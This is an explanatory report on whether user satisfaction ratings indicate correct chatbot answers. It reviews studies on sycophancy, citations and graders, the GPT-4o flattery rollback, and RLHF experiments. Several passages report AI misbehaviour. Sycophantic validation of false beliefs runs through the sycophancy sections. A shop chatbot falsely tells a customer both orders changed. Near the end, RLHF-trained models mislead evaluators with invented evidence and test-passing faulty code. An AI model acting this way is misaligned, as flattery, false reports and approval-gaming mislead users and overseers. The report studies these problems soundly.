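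Even if residents still recognise the same share of errors, doubling the errors adds only 13 or 14 presses a day. Daily counts of this size vary by about 11 through chance alone (the square root of 114), so the city would need weeks of data to be sure of the increase. Moving the button on the screen could have a larger effect. If residents pressed it on 0.6% of other answers instead of 0.5%, the count would rise by about 20 a day.

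The presses are more useful for finding errors than for counting them. An expert who reads all 114 answers in the first column would find 18 or 19 wrong ones, compared with about six in a random sample of the same size. Most of those 18 or 19 would be errors that residents can spot themselves.

### Estimating satisfaction from the conversation

Because few users press rating buttons, many operators try to infer satisfaction from what users write. Nam and colleagues had a language model rate the tone of each message that followed a reply from the coding assistant. About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% positive, so this method produced a signal roughly 13 times as often as the thumbs buttons. Its ratings matched the researchers' labels on 75% of a sample of messages. The model often rated pasted error messages as angry, so the researchers had to separate them from what the developer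 had written.

Written remarks and button presses can give opposite impressions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of a large sample of thumbs ratings from users of Anthropic's Claude in late 2024 were positive. In the Google logs, negative remarks outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. The users and products differ, but Nam and colleagues suggest that written remarks generally skew negative because users often have to complain or clarify to get a better reply, and gain little by writing thanks. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found the same pattern in two public collections of chats, where later messages often contained negative feedback and rarely contained positive feedback.

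Developers whose messages were more positive in tone in one four-week period were slightly more likely to use the assistant in the next. The correlation was 0.15, so tone accounts for about 2% of the variation in who came back. The method also can't score the third of conversations that had only one message. A resident who asks about a deadline, reads the reply and leaves would have no score.

*BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate method, developed at the Chinese company Alibaba, that gives each conversation a satisfaction score from 1 to 5. Usually, a language model writes such a score. BoRP instead uses the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers the model computes internally as it reads.

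The method has the model read the conversation twice, once with a favourable verdict added at the end and once with an unfavourable one. It takes the hidden state at the last word each time and subtracts one from the other:

v = h(conversation + favourable verdict) − h(conversation + unfavourable verdict)

Both readings contain the same topic and wording, so the subtraction removes most of the effect of both. The remaining difference reflects how well each verdict fits the conversation. A regression then converts v, together with two measures of how extreme it is, into a score. Sun and colleagues fitted the regression to 700 real conversations that experts had scored from 1 to 5. It finds the combinations of numbers in v that vary most closely with the experts' scores. Most real conversations get average scores, so the researchers gave extra weight to unusual ones. Without this weighting,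 the regression mostly predicted scores near the middle.

On conversations left out of the fitting, BoRP's agreement with the experts was 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the same model, Qwen3-14B, wrote out its scores, agreement was 0.62, and the larger Qwen3-Max reached 0.73. A smaller version of BoRP also reached 0.73, at about $4 per 100,000 conversations compared with $124 for Qwen3-Max. With the smaller version, the city could score 20,000 conversations a day for less than a dollar, but it would have to run the model itself to access the hidden states.

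BoRP can also estimate how reliable its scores are. It computes a second score from a middle layer of the model, and its error tends to be larger when the two scores differ widely. An operator could use BoRP to score every conversation and have people review only those with a wide gap between the two scores.

However, the scores behind BoRP came from experts who read the conversations, not from the users, so it predicts how satisfactory a conversation would look to an expert with a rubric. Sun and colleagues also expect it to work less well on single exchanges in which the user gives no reaction. If a resident thanks the assistant for the 30-day deadline, the conversation would probably get a high score. When the researchers refitted the method to score other qualities on a public dataset, agreement was 0.70 for verbosity but only 0.50 for correctness.

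Balepur and colleagues tested whether language models could predict users' views. Their system, MyScholarQA, infers a researcher's interests from a set of papers, suggests ways to tailor a report, and then writes the report. It had done well on automated tests with simulated users. In 90-minute interviews, 21 real users, all computer science researchers, rated its output and explained their ratings. They were satisfied with 73% of it. Their complaints revealed nine common faults that the automated tests had missed, such as suggestions that were too narrow and profiles that applied a feature of one paper to all of a person's work.

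The researchers then gave four language models the same material that the users had seen, with definitions of the faults and six examples, and asked them to predict whether the user had been satisfied. For each output that a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, so a program that always answered "satisfied" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the four models did significantly better than this majority-class baseline. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that a different prompt or a model trained on more ratings might do better. Personalised reports are an especially hard case, since their quality depends on what one person wants. Still, the result shows why agreement with experts can't substitute for agreement with users.

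### The case for written feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that if language models predict users' reactions badly, the reactions may contain information that the models lack. They were responding to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, which had concluded that written feedback is too noisy to be of much use for improving models. In that study, an automated scorer rated answers that a model had rewritten from scratch higher than answers it had rewritten with the user's feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that the scorer was at fault.

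They tested this by planting errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics. A language model damaged each answer in four ways, by reversing cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, swapping a name or inverting a condition. The same model wrote simulated user feedback about each error. Two other models, or in one case the same model, then tried to improve the damaged answers with and without this feedback. The table shows how often they fixed the planted error. The two middle rows come from a smaller sample.

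| Feedback the model received | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 49% |
| The answer is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What the problem is | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

Feedback helped at every level of detail, and it helped most when it explained the fix. The second row is closest to a thumbs-down, which signals to the model only that something is wrong.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. They first removed feedback that applied only to one person, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe, which eliminated about half. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without it, and Qwen3-8B did so in 53% and 26%. This evidence is weaker, partly because nobody had established that the users were right. The grader checked only whether the new answer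 did what the user had asked, which is easier for a model that has seen the request. The grader's verdicts also agreed poorly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors).

The researchers then took the cases where only the answer written with feedback had resolved the problem. They showed both answers, but not the feedback, to a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked which was better. It chose the repaired answer in 55% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 81% for Qwen3-8B on the planted errors, and in 34% and 54% on the real conversations. In the remaining cases it preferred the faulty answer or called a tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro often missed errors that a model of similar ability could not fix on its own. People might not have done better, as the annotators found long answers so hard to compare that the researchers dropped the human version of this test.

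Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that feedback supplies something that models have not learned. This is true by design for the planted errors, because the model that wrote the feedback had information about where the error was. But the title overstates the results, since the grader did detect most of the repairs to Qwen3-8B's answers. Either way, if a resident writes, "My letter says 10 days," the city should have an expert check the answer even if its automated grader passed it. The letter may be newer than any page the grader has processed, or the resident may have misread it.

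### Asking users what they wanted to do

A thumbs-up doesn't record what the user was trying to accomplish. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that collects this information. Users submit a link to a ChatGPT conversation, describe its purpose and how it went, and rate it from 1 to 5. In a two-week pilot, 26 students at an American university used ChatGPT as they normally would and reported conversations they thought worth reflecting on. Two of the researchers read the notes and transcripts for 194 conversations and classed a conversation as a failure if the student's note or rating indicated that the goal had not been met.

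The average rating was 4.19, and 80% of conversations got a 4 or 5, yet 45 conversations (23%) were failures. Only 12 conversations (6%) got a 1 or 2, so at least 33 of the failures got a 3 or higher. An operator who investigated only the low ratings would have missed them. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and gave the conversation a 4, but noted that the answers were inaccurate about 10% of the time.

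In the pilot, students reported failure in 30% of conversations with at least one follow-up message and in 12% of those without. Nam and colleagues found a similar pattern at Google, where conversations with a negative tone averaged about ten messages, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. An operator who treats long conversations as a sign of engagement may therefore be counting people in difficulty. But 70% of the students' conversations with follow-ups had no reported failure, so a follow-up message is only weak evidence that a particular conversation failed.

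These rates describe only the conversations the students chose to submit, and may not match their overall use of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's most common failure was misinterpreting the request (15 cases), which a user can easily notice. Only seven failures were factual errors. A student who believed a wrong answer would have reported a success, and Ojewale and colleagues regard seven as a lower bound.

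## Are satisfied users a sign of correct answers?

People often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so they are poor judges of whether the reply is right. They judge it by what they can see, such as how confident it sounds, how detailed it is, whether it includes citations and whether it matches what they already think. The resident who reads that she has 30 days to report her job, when the correct limit is 10, has no other figure to compare it with. The reply is clear and links to a page on the city's website, so it looks as good to her as the correct one would.

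Lay readers have little basis for judging whether medical advice is correct. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 questions from a telemedicine site and asked four physicians to judge the answers' accuracy. Lay participants then rated a selection of AI and doctors' answers without knowing who had written them. They rated the AI answers that the physicians considered inaccurate about as valid, trustworthy and satisfactory as the doctors' answers. Accurate AI answers got higher ratings than the doctors' answers, so approval was some indication of accuracy. But accurate and inaccurate AI answers hardly differed in length, tone or reading difficulty, and participants found both equally easy to understand. The model is several generations old and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but patients still can't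 recognise a fluent wrong answer by its style.

### Confidence and length

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones by reading the model's explanation. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a language model's answer and its reasons, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some participants got multiple-choice exam questions from many fields and others got trivia. The researchers picked questions of varying difficulty, so the models got only 50–63% of them right.

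With the models' ordinary explanations, participants' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60 (0.5 is guessing). The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about errors that the explanations didn't convey. Participants' own knowledge didn't make up for this. On the exam questions, participants also had to answer, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

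In a second experiment, the researchers varied how confident the explanations sounded (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and how long they were. Each step up in stated confidence made participants more confident that the answer was right. So did each step up in length, from a bare answer with a statement of certainty (about 9 words) to a short explanation (24–34 words) and a long one (64–115 words). The extra text didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

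Stated confidence can be a useful cue if it reflects how likely the model is to be right. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants' estimates better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. An assistant that wrote "I'm not sure" when it was likely to be wrong might therefore get more informative ratings from its users. This is an extrapolation, because the participants rated how likely the answers were to be correct, not how satisfied they were with them.

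### Citations

In principle a citation is a better cue than a confident tone, because the reader can open the source and check. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested whether trust depends on the links being valid. Their 4,927 participants, a representative sample of American adults, read search results on nine topics, such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Some saw AI-written answers with reference links, and others saw the same text without them. The researchers randomly varied whether these links were valid or were broken or invented. Participants then rated each answer on qualities such as accuracy, believability and completeness, and the researchers combined the ratings into a measure of trust.

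Links in the answers raised participants' trust, and invalid links raised it as much as valid ones. Participants were free to click, and those with links clicked more and spent longer on the answers. But participants who trusted the answers more spent less time examining them. Links had a statistically significant effect for only three of the nine topics when each was analyzed separately, so the result may not hold for every kind of question.

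In the same experiment, highlighting passages by the model's level of certainty lowered participants' trust, even when some of the highlights marked high certainty. Showing users how uncertain the model is could therefore lower a chatbot's ratings while making its answers easier to judge. Participants also trusted answers more when told that most users had found them helpful than when told that few had, although the researchers had generated the percentages at random. Displaying a chatbot's past ratings may influence later ones.

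Votes on a public comparison site also weren't a reliable sign that an answer's citations supported its claims. In *Search Arena* (2025), users compared answers from two models that could search the web and voted for the better one. Answers with more citations won more often (the coefficient was 0.209 in a statistical model of the votes, where 0 would mean no effect). *Search Arena* also checked whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. An answer's chances of winning rose with the number of supporting citations and with the number of irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

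People who know the field and can check the sources seem less impressed by long, heavily cited answers. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers with access to the cited sources chose the better of two AI-written answers to scientific questions. If an answer had one standard deviation more citations than its rival, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points. A similar increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points, and length made no significant difference. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, expert judges also marked down answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists. The effects are small, and the judges of the two sites differ in more than expertise, but the results show that a preference for long, heavily cited answers isn't universal.

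### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. A GPT-4o update became notorious for it in 2025. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants on how sycophancy affects people who ask for advice. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that endorsed their conduct or one that disapproved of it.

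Participants who used the endorsing chatbot rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. On a seven-point scale, they were also about one point more convinced that they had been in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in disputes where an online community had judged the person to be in the wrong. Participants again rated the endorsing reply higher in quality, although it contradicted that judgment. In one of these experiments, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but the reply swayed both groups equally.

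These experiments don't show that people prefer false statements to true ones, because a quarrel between friends has no established correct answer. They also lacked a neutral condition. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the same title that they instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the gap in ratings may therefore come from a dislike of condemnation rather than a taste for flattery. Both would bias a satisfaction score against correct answers that disappoint the user, such as a "no" to a resident who writes, "So I'm fine if I report the job next month?"

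*Who's in Charge?* used a language model to classify more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, looking for ones in which Claude might distort a user's view of reality, make moral judgments on the user's behalf or take over personal decisions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this got a thumbs up more often than average, as did conversations in which users had visibly adopted a false belief. In a separate sample, the risk of false beliefs came mainly from Claude validating what users already thought, and much less often from Claude making something up.

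Approval was well below average when users had acted or made a judgment against their own values, often with signs of regret. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and wished they hadn't. The study can't show how the same users would have rated a franker reply, and users choose which conversations to rate. But the pattern suggests that harm lowers ratings mostly after the user has noticed it.

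### GAUGE and the base rate

None of these studies of live users could check whether the chatbot had solved the user's problem. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, used tasks for which a program can check. The three Amazon researchers had language models play customers of an online shop or an airline, with requests such as changing an order or rebooking a flight. A chatbot with tools handled each request. Afterwards, a program compared the company's database with the state it should have been in. (For the shop, a language model also checked some of what the chatbot had said, which changed the result in 4.5% of cases.)

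The main test covered about 3,700 conversations and 25 configurations, which were models from six providers at different settings. A smaller test used 12 configurations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers deliberately impaired four of these 12, for example by stopping the chatbot after six steps.

Three people then read 150 conversations, apparently from the smaller test, and rated each from 1 to 7 for satisfaction. They did not know which configuration a conversation came from or whether the task had succeeded. The researchers counted a score of 5 or more as satisfied. The table shows the results, with the second row worked out from the totals.

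| | Task failed | Task succeeded | Share failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel satisfied | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Panel not satisfied | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
| All conversations | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

The panel's satisfaction was uninformative about whether a conversation had failed. The failure rate was 57.5% among satisfied conversations, practically the same as the 57.3% among all conversations. An operator could treat satisfaction as a warning sign only if failure were noticeably more common among satisfied conversations than among the others. If satisfaction were equally uninformative for the benefits assistant, where 5% of answers are wrong, then 5% of the answers that satisfied residents would be wrong.

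Bodhwani and colleagues also compare the 57.5% with a ceiling of 20%, the most failures they think a sound release test should let through. The difference is highly significant, but we learn little about satisfaction from it, because more than half the conversations failed and a random selection would also have exceeded the ceiling.

With only 40 conversations, the margin of error on the 57.5% is about ±15 points, so this comparison alone can't rule out that satisfaction was moderately useful or moderately misleading. The full range of ratings across all 150 conversations is better evidence. Satisfaction and success had a correlation of −0.15, and the approximate 95% interval from this sample, −0.30 to 0.01, almost rules out a positive link. The panel's ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return were no better guides to success.

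In one conversation, the chatbot failed its task but still satisfied the customer and the panel. The customer had asked the shop to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a purple V-neck. The chatbot told him that both changes had gone through, but one of the orders remained unchanged. He ended the chat satisfied, and the panel gave it 5.5 out of 7.

The panel's members largely agreed with each other in their ratings (0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha), and two language models predicted the panel's satisfaction about as well as one person's ratings predicted another's. A tool that estimates satisfaction from the text, such as Alibaba's BoRP, could therefore match human ratings in a careful comparison without showing whether the chatbot did what the customer asked.

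### A grader that could see the tool calls

In the main test, language models graded the conversations in two roles. The "shopper" saw only what a customer would see and rated how the chat felt. The "supervisor" also saw the tool calls and the customer's goal and scored whether the chatbot had followed the company's rules and solved the problem.

| Rater | Failed, among conversations it approved | Failed, among all conversations | AUROC |
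|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel (150 conversations) | 57.5% | 57.3% | 0.44 |
| Simulated shopper (main test) | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.49 |
| Simulated supervisor (main test) | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.73 |

Conversations were half as likely to have failed if the supervisor approved them. Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a grader's reliability depends on the evidence it can see, not on how capable it is. Their comparison supports this only in part, because the two roles had different instructions as well as different evidence. The supervisor was also much less useful on the panel's 150 conversations, where 48% of those it approved had failed. It gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7, even though it could see the tool calls.

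Averaged over many conversations, the supervisor's scores ranked the 25 configurations in nearly the same order as their actual success rates (a rank correlation of 0.94). Most of that agreement comes from pairs of configurations with very different success rates. Among 211 pairs whose success rates were at least 10 percentage points apart, the worse configuration got the higher score in only 0.9%. Among the 87 pairs with smaller differences, it did so in 27, or 31%. The 95% interval for that error rate runs from 12% to 50%, so it just reaches the 50% expected from guessing.

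Averaging the scores of four different graders also produced 27 wrong choices, because the graders tended to misjudge the same pairs. Letting the grader abstain when two scores were too close lowered the rate of wrong choices to 14.8%, but left more than half of the close pairs undecided. Some of the 27 choices may not have been mistakes, because the measured success rates have standard errors of 3 to 6 points, which makes the true order of two similar chatbots uncertain. Still, the close pairs matter most to an operator, because a new version of a chatbot is often only slightly better or worse than the old one.

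Bodhwani and colleagues also used ratings from people to look for satisfied users with wrong answers in 50 maths tutoring conversations. People rated 31 of the conversations 8 or more out of 10, and 12 of those 31 (38.7%) ended in a wrong answer. One conversation rated 10 out of 10 was about how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that one player makes 30 passes, but then gave the total as 165 instead of 330.

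The researchers present this as a replication, but they give no failure rate for all 50 conversations. That rate could be from 24% to 62%, depending on how many of the other 19 were wrong. Highly rated answers were more likely than the rest to be correct if the rate was close to 62%, but less likely if it was close to 24%. The tutoring result therefore confirms that people can be very satisfied with a wrong answer, but it can't show whether satisfaction was uninformative.

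### Simulated customers and other people's problems

The customers in the main experiments were language models, which may be easier or harder to please than people. The researchers repeated part of the smaller test with GPT-5.4 as the customer instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and again found that many satisfied conversations had failed. With both customers, the failure rate among satisfied conversations was well above the researchers' 20% ceiling, but lower than the rate among all conversations. It was 53% compared with 68% overall for the Claude customer, and 70% compared with 79% overall for the GPT-5.4 customer. Satisfaction therefore carried some information in this part of the study, but not enough to rely on.

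Satisfaction also depended on the customer's temperament. The researchers gave their simulated customers six personalities, including cooperative, impatient and anxious. The chatbots solved the problems of anxious customers and sceptical hagglers equally often (38% of the time), but the two groups' satisfaction ratings differed by 1.2 points out of 7. A change in the mix of customers could therefore change a chatbot's satisfaction score even if it solved problems just as often.

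The human panel was reading about other people's problems. A real customer waiting for a T-shirt might have known how many orders he had placed and noticed that one was missing. The panel was also told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and warned that a chatbot can feel great without solving the problem. These instructions may have led the panel to separate satisfaction from success more than real customers would. But a real customer who answers a survey at the end of a chat usually can't see the company's database either.

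The sample was stratified, so its 57.3% failure rate doesn't describe any live service. It also mixed working and crippled configurations, whose average scores complicate the finding of no link. Three of the four crippled configurations got the panel's lowest averages (2.7 to 3.1), so people did notice some kinds of breakdown. The fourth, which stopped after six steps, completed no tasks but averaged 4.6, the second-highest score of the twelve configurations.

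The crippled configurations almost always failed, and the panel rated three of them poorly, which should have produced a positive link between satisfaction and success. There was none overall, so the panel probably preferred the working configurations' failed conversations to their successful ones. Bodhwani and colleagues don't examine this. The reason may be that a company's rules sometimes require the chatbot to refuse a request. If the chatbot wrongly grants a refund, it fails the task but pleases the customer. The benefits assistant could do the same by telling people they qualify when they don't.

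### When satisfaction is informative

Satisfaction carries information when wrong answers satisfy fewer people than right ones do. Let e be the error rate per answer, w the share of users who are satisfied after a wrong answer, and r the share who are satisfied after a right one. Then

share of wrong answers among satisfied users = ew / (ew + (1 − e)r)

If w and r are equal, they cancel out and the result is e. They were nearly equal for the GAUGE panel, which was satisfied with 26.7% of the failed conversations and 26.6% of the successful ones. The table applies the formula to the benefits assistant, with an error rate of 5% and 80% of residents satisfied after a right answer.

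| Satisfied after a wrong answer | Wrong, among satisfied residents | Wrong, among dissatisfied residents |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 40% | 2.6% | 13.6% |
| 8% | 0.5% | 19.5% |

In the first row, satisfied residents are less likely than dissatisfied ones to have received a right answer. In the second, satisfaction does not indicate whether the answer was right. In the last row, satisfaction is a very good sign of a right answer, because residents recognise and dislike almost every wrong one. Even then, about four in five dissatisfied residents received a right answer.

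The last row is most plausible when users see the result before they rate the answer. If a chatbot writes code that doesn't run, the programmer gets an error message within seconds. If it says it has booked a flight, the traveller can check for the airline's confirmation. Neither check is complete, since code can run and still produce a wrong total, and a confirmation can show the wrong date. But both give the user evidence that doesn't come from the chatbot.

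A benefits deadline is different because the consequences arrive weeks later. The city could send its survey then, instead of at the end of the chat. By then, residents who had relied on the 30-day reply would have heard that they reported too late, and their ratings would reflect it. But fewer people would answer a late survey, and some would be unhappy with a correct decision to cut their payments. If the city can link conversations to case records, it can find late reports there without a survey.

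Being able to check an answer helps only if people do check it. Anyone reading the maths conversation could have multiplied 30 by 11. Li and Aral's participants could have opened the invented links, and some presumably did, but too few to change average trust. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that expertise helps, but a public chatbot's users have less of it than the researchers who judged those scientific answers.

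Satisfaction ratings can also help identify the better of two chatbots when the difference between them is large. In GAUGE's main test, the simulated shopper's average ratings were higher for the better chatbot in about 90% of the pairs whose success rates differed by at least 10 points. Weak models are often easy to spot because they communicate badly as well as failing at the task. But even a much larger gap may not show up in the ratings if the weaker model communicates well. One configuration of Qwen3-32B completed 37% of its tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 77%, but the simulated shopper gave both an average of 5.6 out of 7.

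## What happens when user approval decides which model is trained and released?

A satisfaction score that reveals little about accuracy does limited harm if the city only monitors it. The score may mislead a manager, but it does not change the benefits assistant's answers. If the city releases whichever version scores higher, or a developer trains a model to score well, they are optimising for the score, which affects the answers residents get.

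In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 questions to the assistant have a correct answer that residents don't want to hear, such as "No, you don't qualify." Regardless of whether an answer is true, residents approve of 35% of unwelcome answers and 85% of all others. Three versions of the assistant each make 50 mistakes on the other 900 questions and differ only in how often they wrongly say yes to the first 100.

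| Version | Wrong "yes" answers | Approval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 100 | 80% | 95% |
| B | 40 of 100 | 82% | 91% |
| C | 100 of 100 | 85% | 85% |

A city that releases the version with the highest approval gets version C, which is wrong three times as often as version A. Approval is an unsafe target here because it is easier to raise by replacing a true "no" with a false "yes" than by improving the answers. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimising it.

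Training on user approval can make a model more flattering, while choosing between finished versions can only favor flattery they already contain. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores are based on people's judgments and usually come from a second model trained to predict those judgments.

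### What an A/B test can and can't settle

Operators normally compare versions with an A/B test. They randomly assign each user to the current version or the new one for the whole test, then compare an outcome chosen in advance. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, call this outcome the overall evaluation criterion. Testing is worthwhile because intuition is a poor guide. At Microsoft, where Kohavi and his colleagues worked, only about a third of the ideas tested improved the measure they targeted.

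Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the version they get, including things nobody recorded. People whose benefits the city has just cut are equally likely to be in either group, and news of a rule change reaches both. A difference too large to be chance must therefore come from the version. Operators can check the test system with an A/A test, in which both groups get the same version. A significant difference should appear only about 5% of the time.

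This guarantee applies only when the comparison includes everyone in each group. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta tests every update to a chatbot on the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth reflects how often users engage at all, and depth is the average amount of engagement among those who do. If a new version drove casual users away, depth would rise even though nobody used the chatbot more. Breadth would fall, so an operator has to read the two measures together. Thumbs ratings have a similar weakness because a new version can change which users leave them.

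Randomisation also can't make up for a badly chosen outcome measure. In one experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more ads. The bug did cause both increases, so Bing would have kept it if it had chosen versions by either measure.

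Kohavi and colleagues found a better measure by splitting the number of queries into parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The design of an A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so the test can't measure changes in that number. Queries per session should fall, if people still find what they need. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back, and Bing made sessions per user a key part of its criterion.

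Many operators measure several outcomes at once, which also raises the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference. If an operator compares two identical versions on 20 unrelated measures, there is a 64% chance that at least one difference will look significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95^20). *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how the programming assistant's developers choose target measures before each test and add "guardrail" measures, which detect whether the target improved by undesirable means. They consider the results together with hands-on testing and don't act on a single favourable number.

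### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, that flattered users, even though it had A/B tests, offline evaluations and hands-on testing. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's account. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from The New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

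The update made several changes, including to memory and the freshness of the training data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. Offline evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI then ran A/B tests with a small number of users, comparing versions on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. According to four employees, one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

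Experienced staff also try out each new model before release, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some thought this one felt slightly off. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The release process included no test for sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against favourable numbers, and it decided to release the update.

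The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. OpenAI spent the next two days monitoring early usage, user feedback and internal signals, while vocal users complained about absurd flattery. By Sunday the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, from March, and this took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored March version.

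The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's evaluations and A/B tests had failed to show this, and it had released the model despite testers' doubts. OpenAI is less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. It believed that these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

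Other accounts attribute the problem more firmly to user feedback. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to the heavy weight given to exchanges that users had liked. Neither of OpenAI's statements describes an experiment that repeated the training without the thumbs reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

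### The measurement on GPT-5

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour such as hallucination or deception, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It planned to let volunteers test some models early and comment on them, and promised to publish known limitations with each update.

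For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI also trained against sycophancy by scoring answers to production-like conversations for it and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for gpt-5-main. OpenAI then checked a random sample of answers from early A/B tests on live traffic and found sycophancy 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paid users.

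The A/B tests that had favoured HH could thus have revealed its fault if OpenAI had measured sycophancy in them. But the GPT-5 result is preliminary, and OpenAI gives only relative reductions, so a fall of 69% could be from 10% of answers to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. GPT-5 was also trained to lower its sycophancy score, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether the same grader scored the training answers and the live ones. If so, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader recognises, and the real improvement would be smaller.

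Some users disliked the new model and found it colder. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that it wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Experiments on training for approval

Two experiments from 2024 had already shown how training for approval can go wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled how people had checked programs in a pilot study. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten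 to judge a program, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the correct ones.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

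Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed the tests the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the imperfect reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. The evaluators were under time pressure, but most chatbot users spend even less time checking answers.

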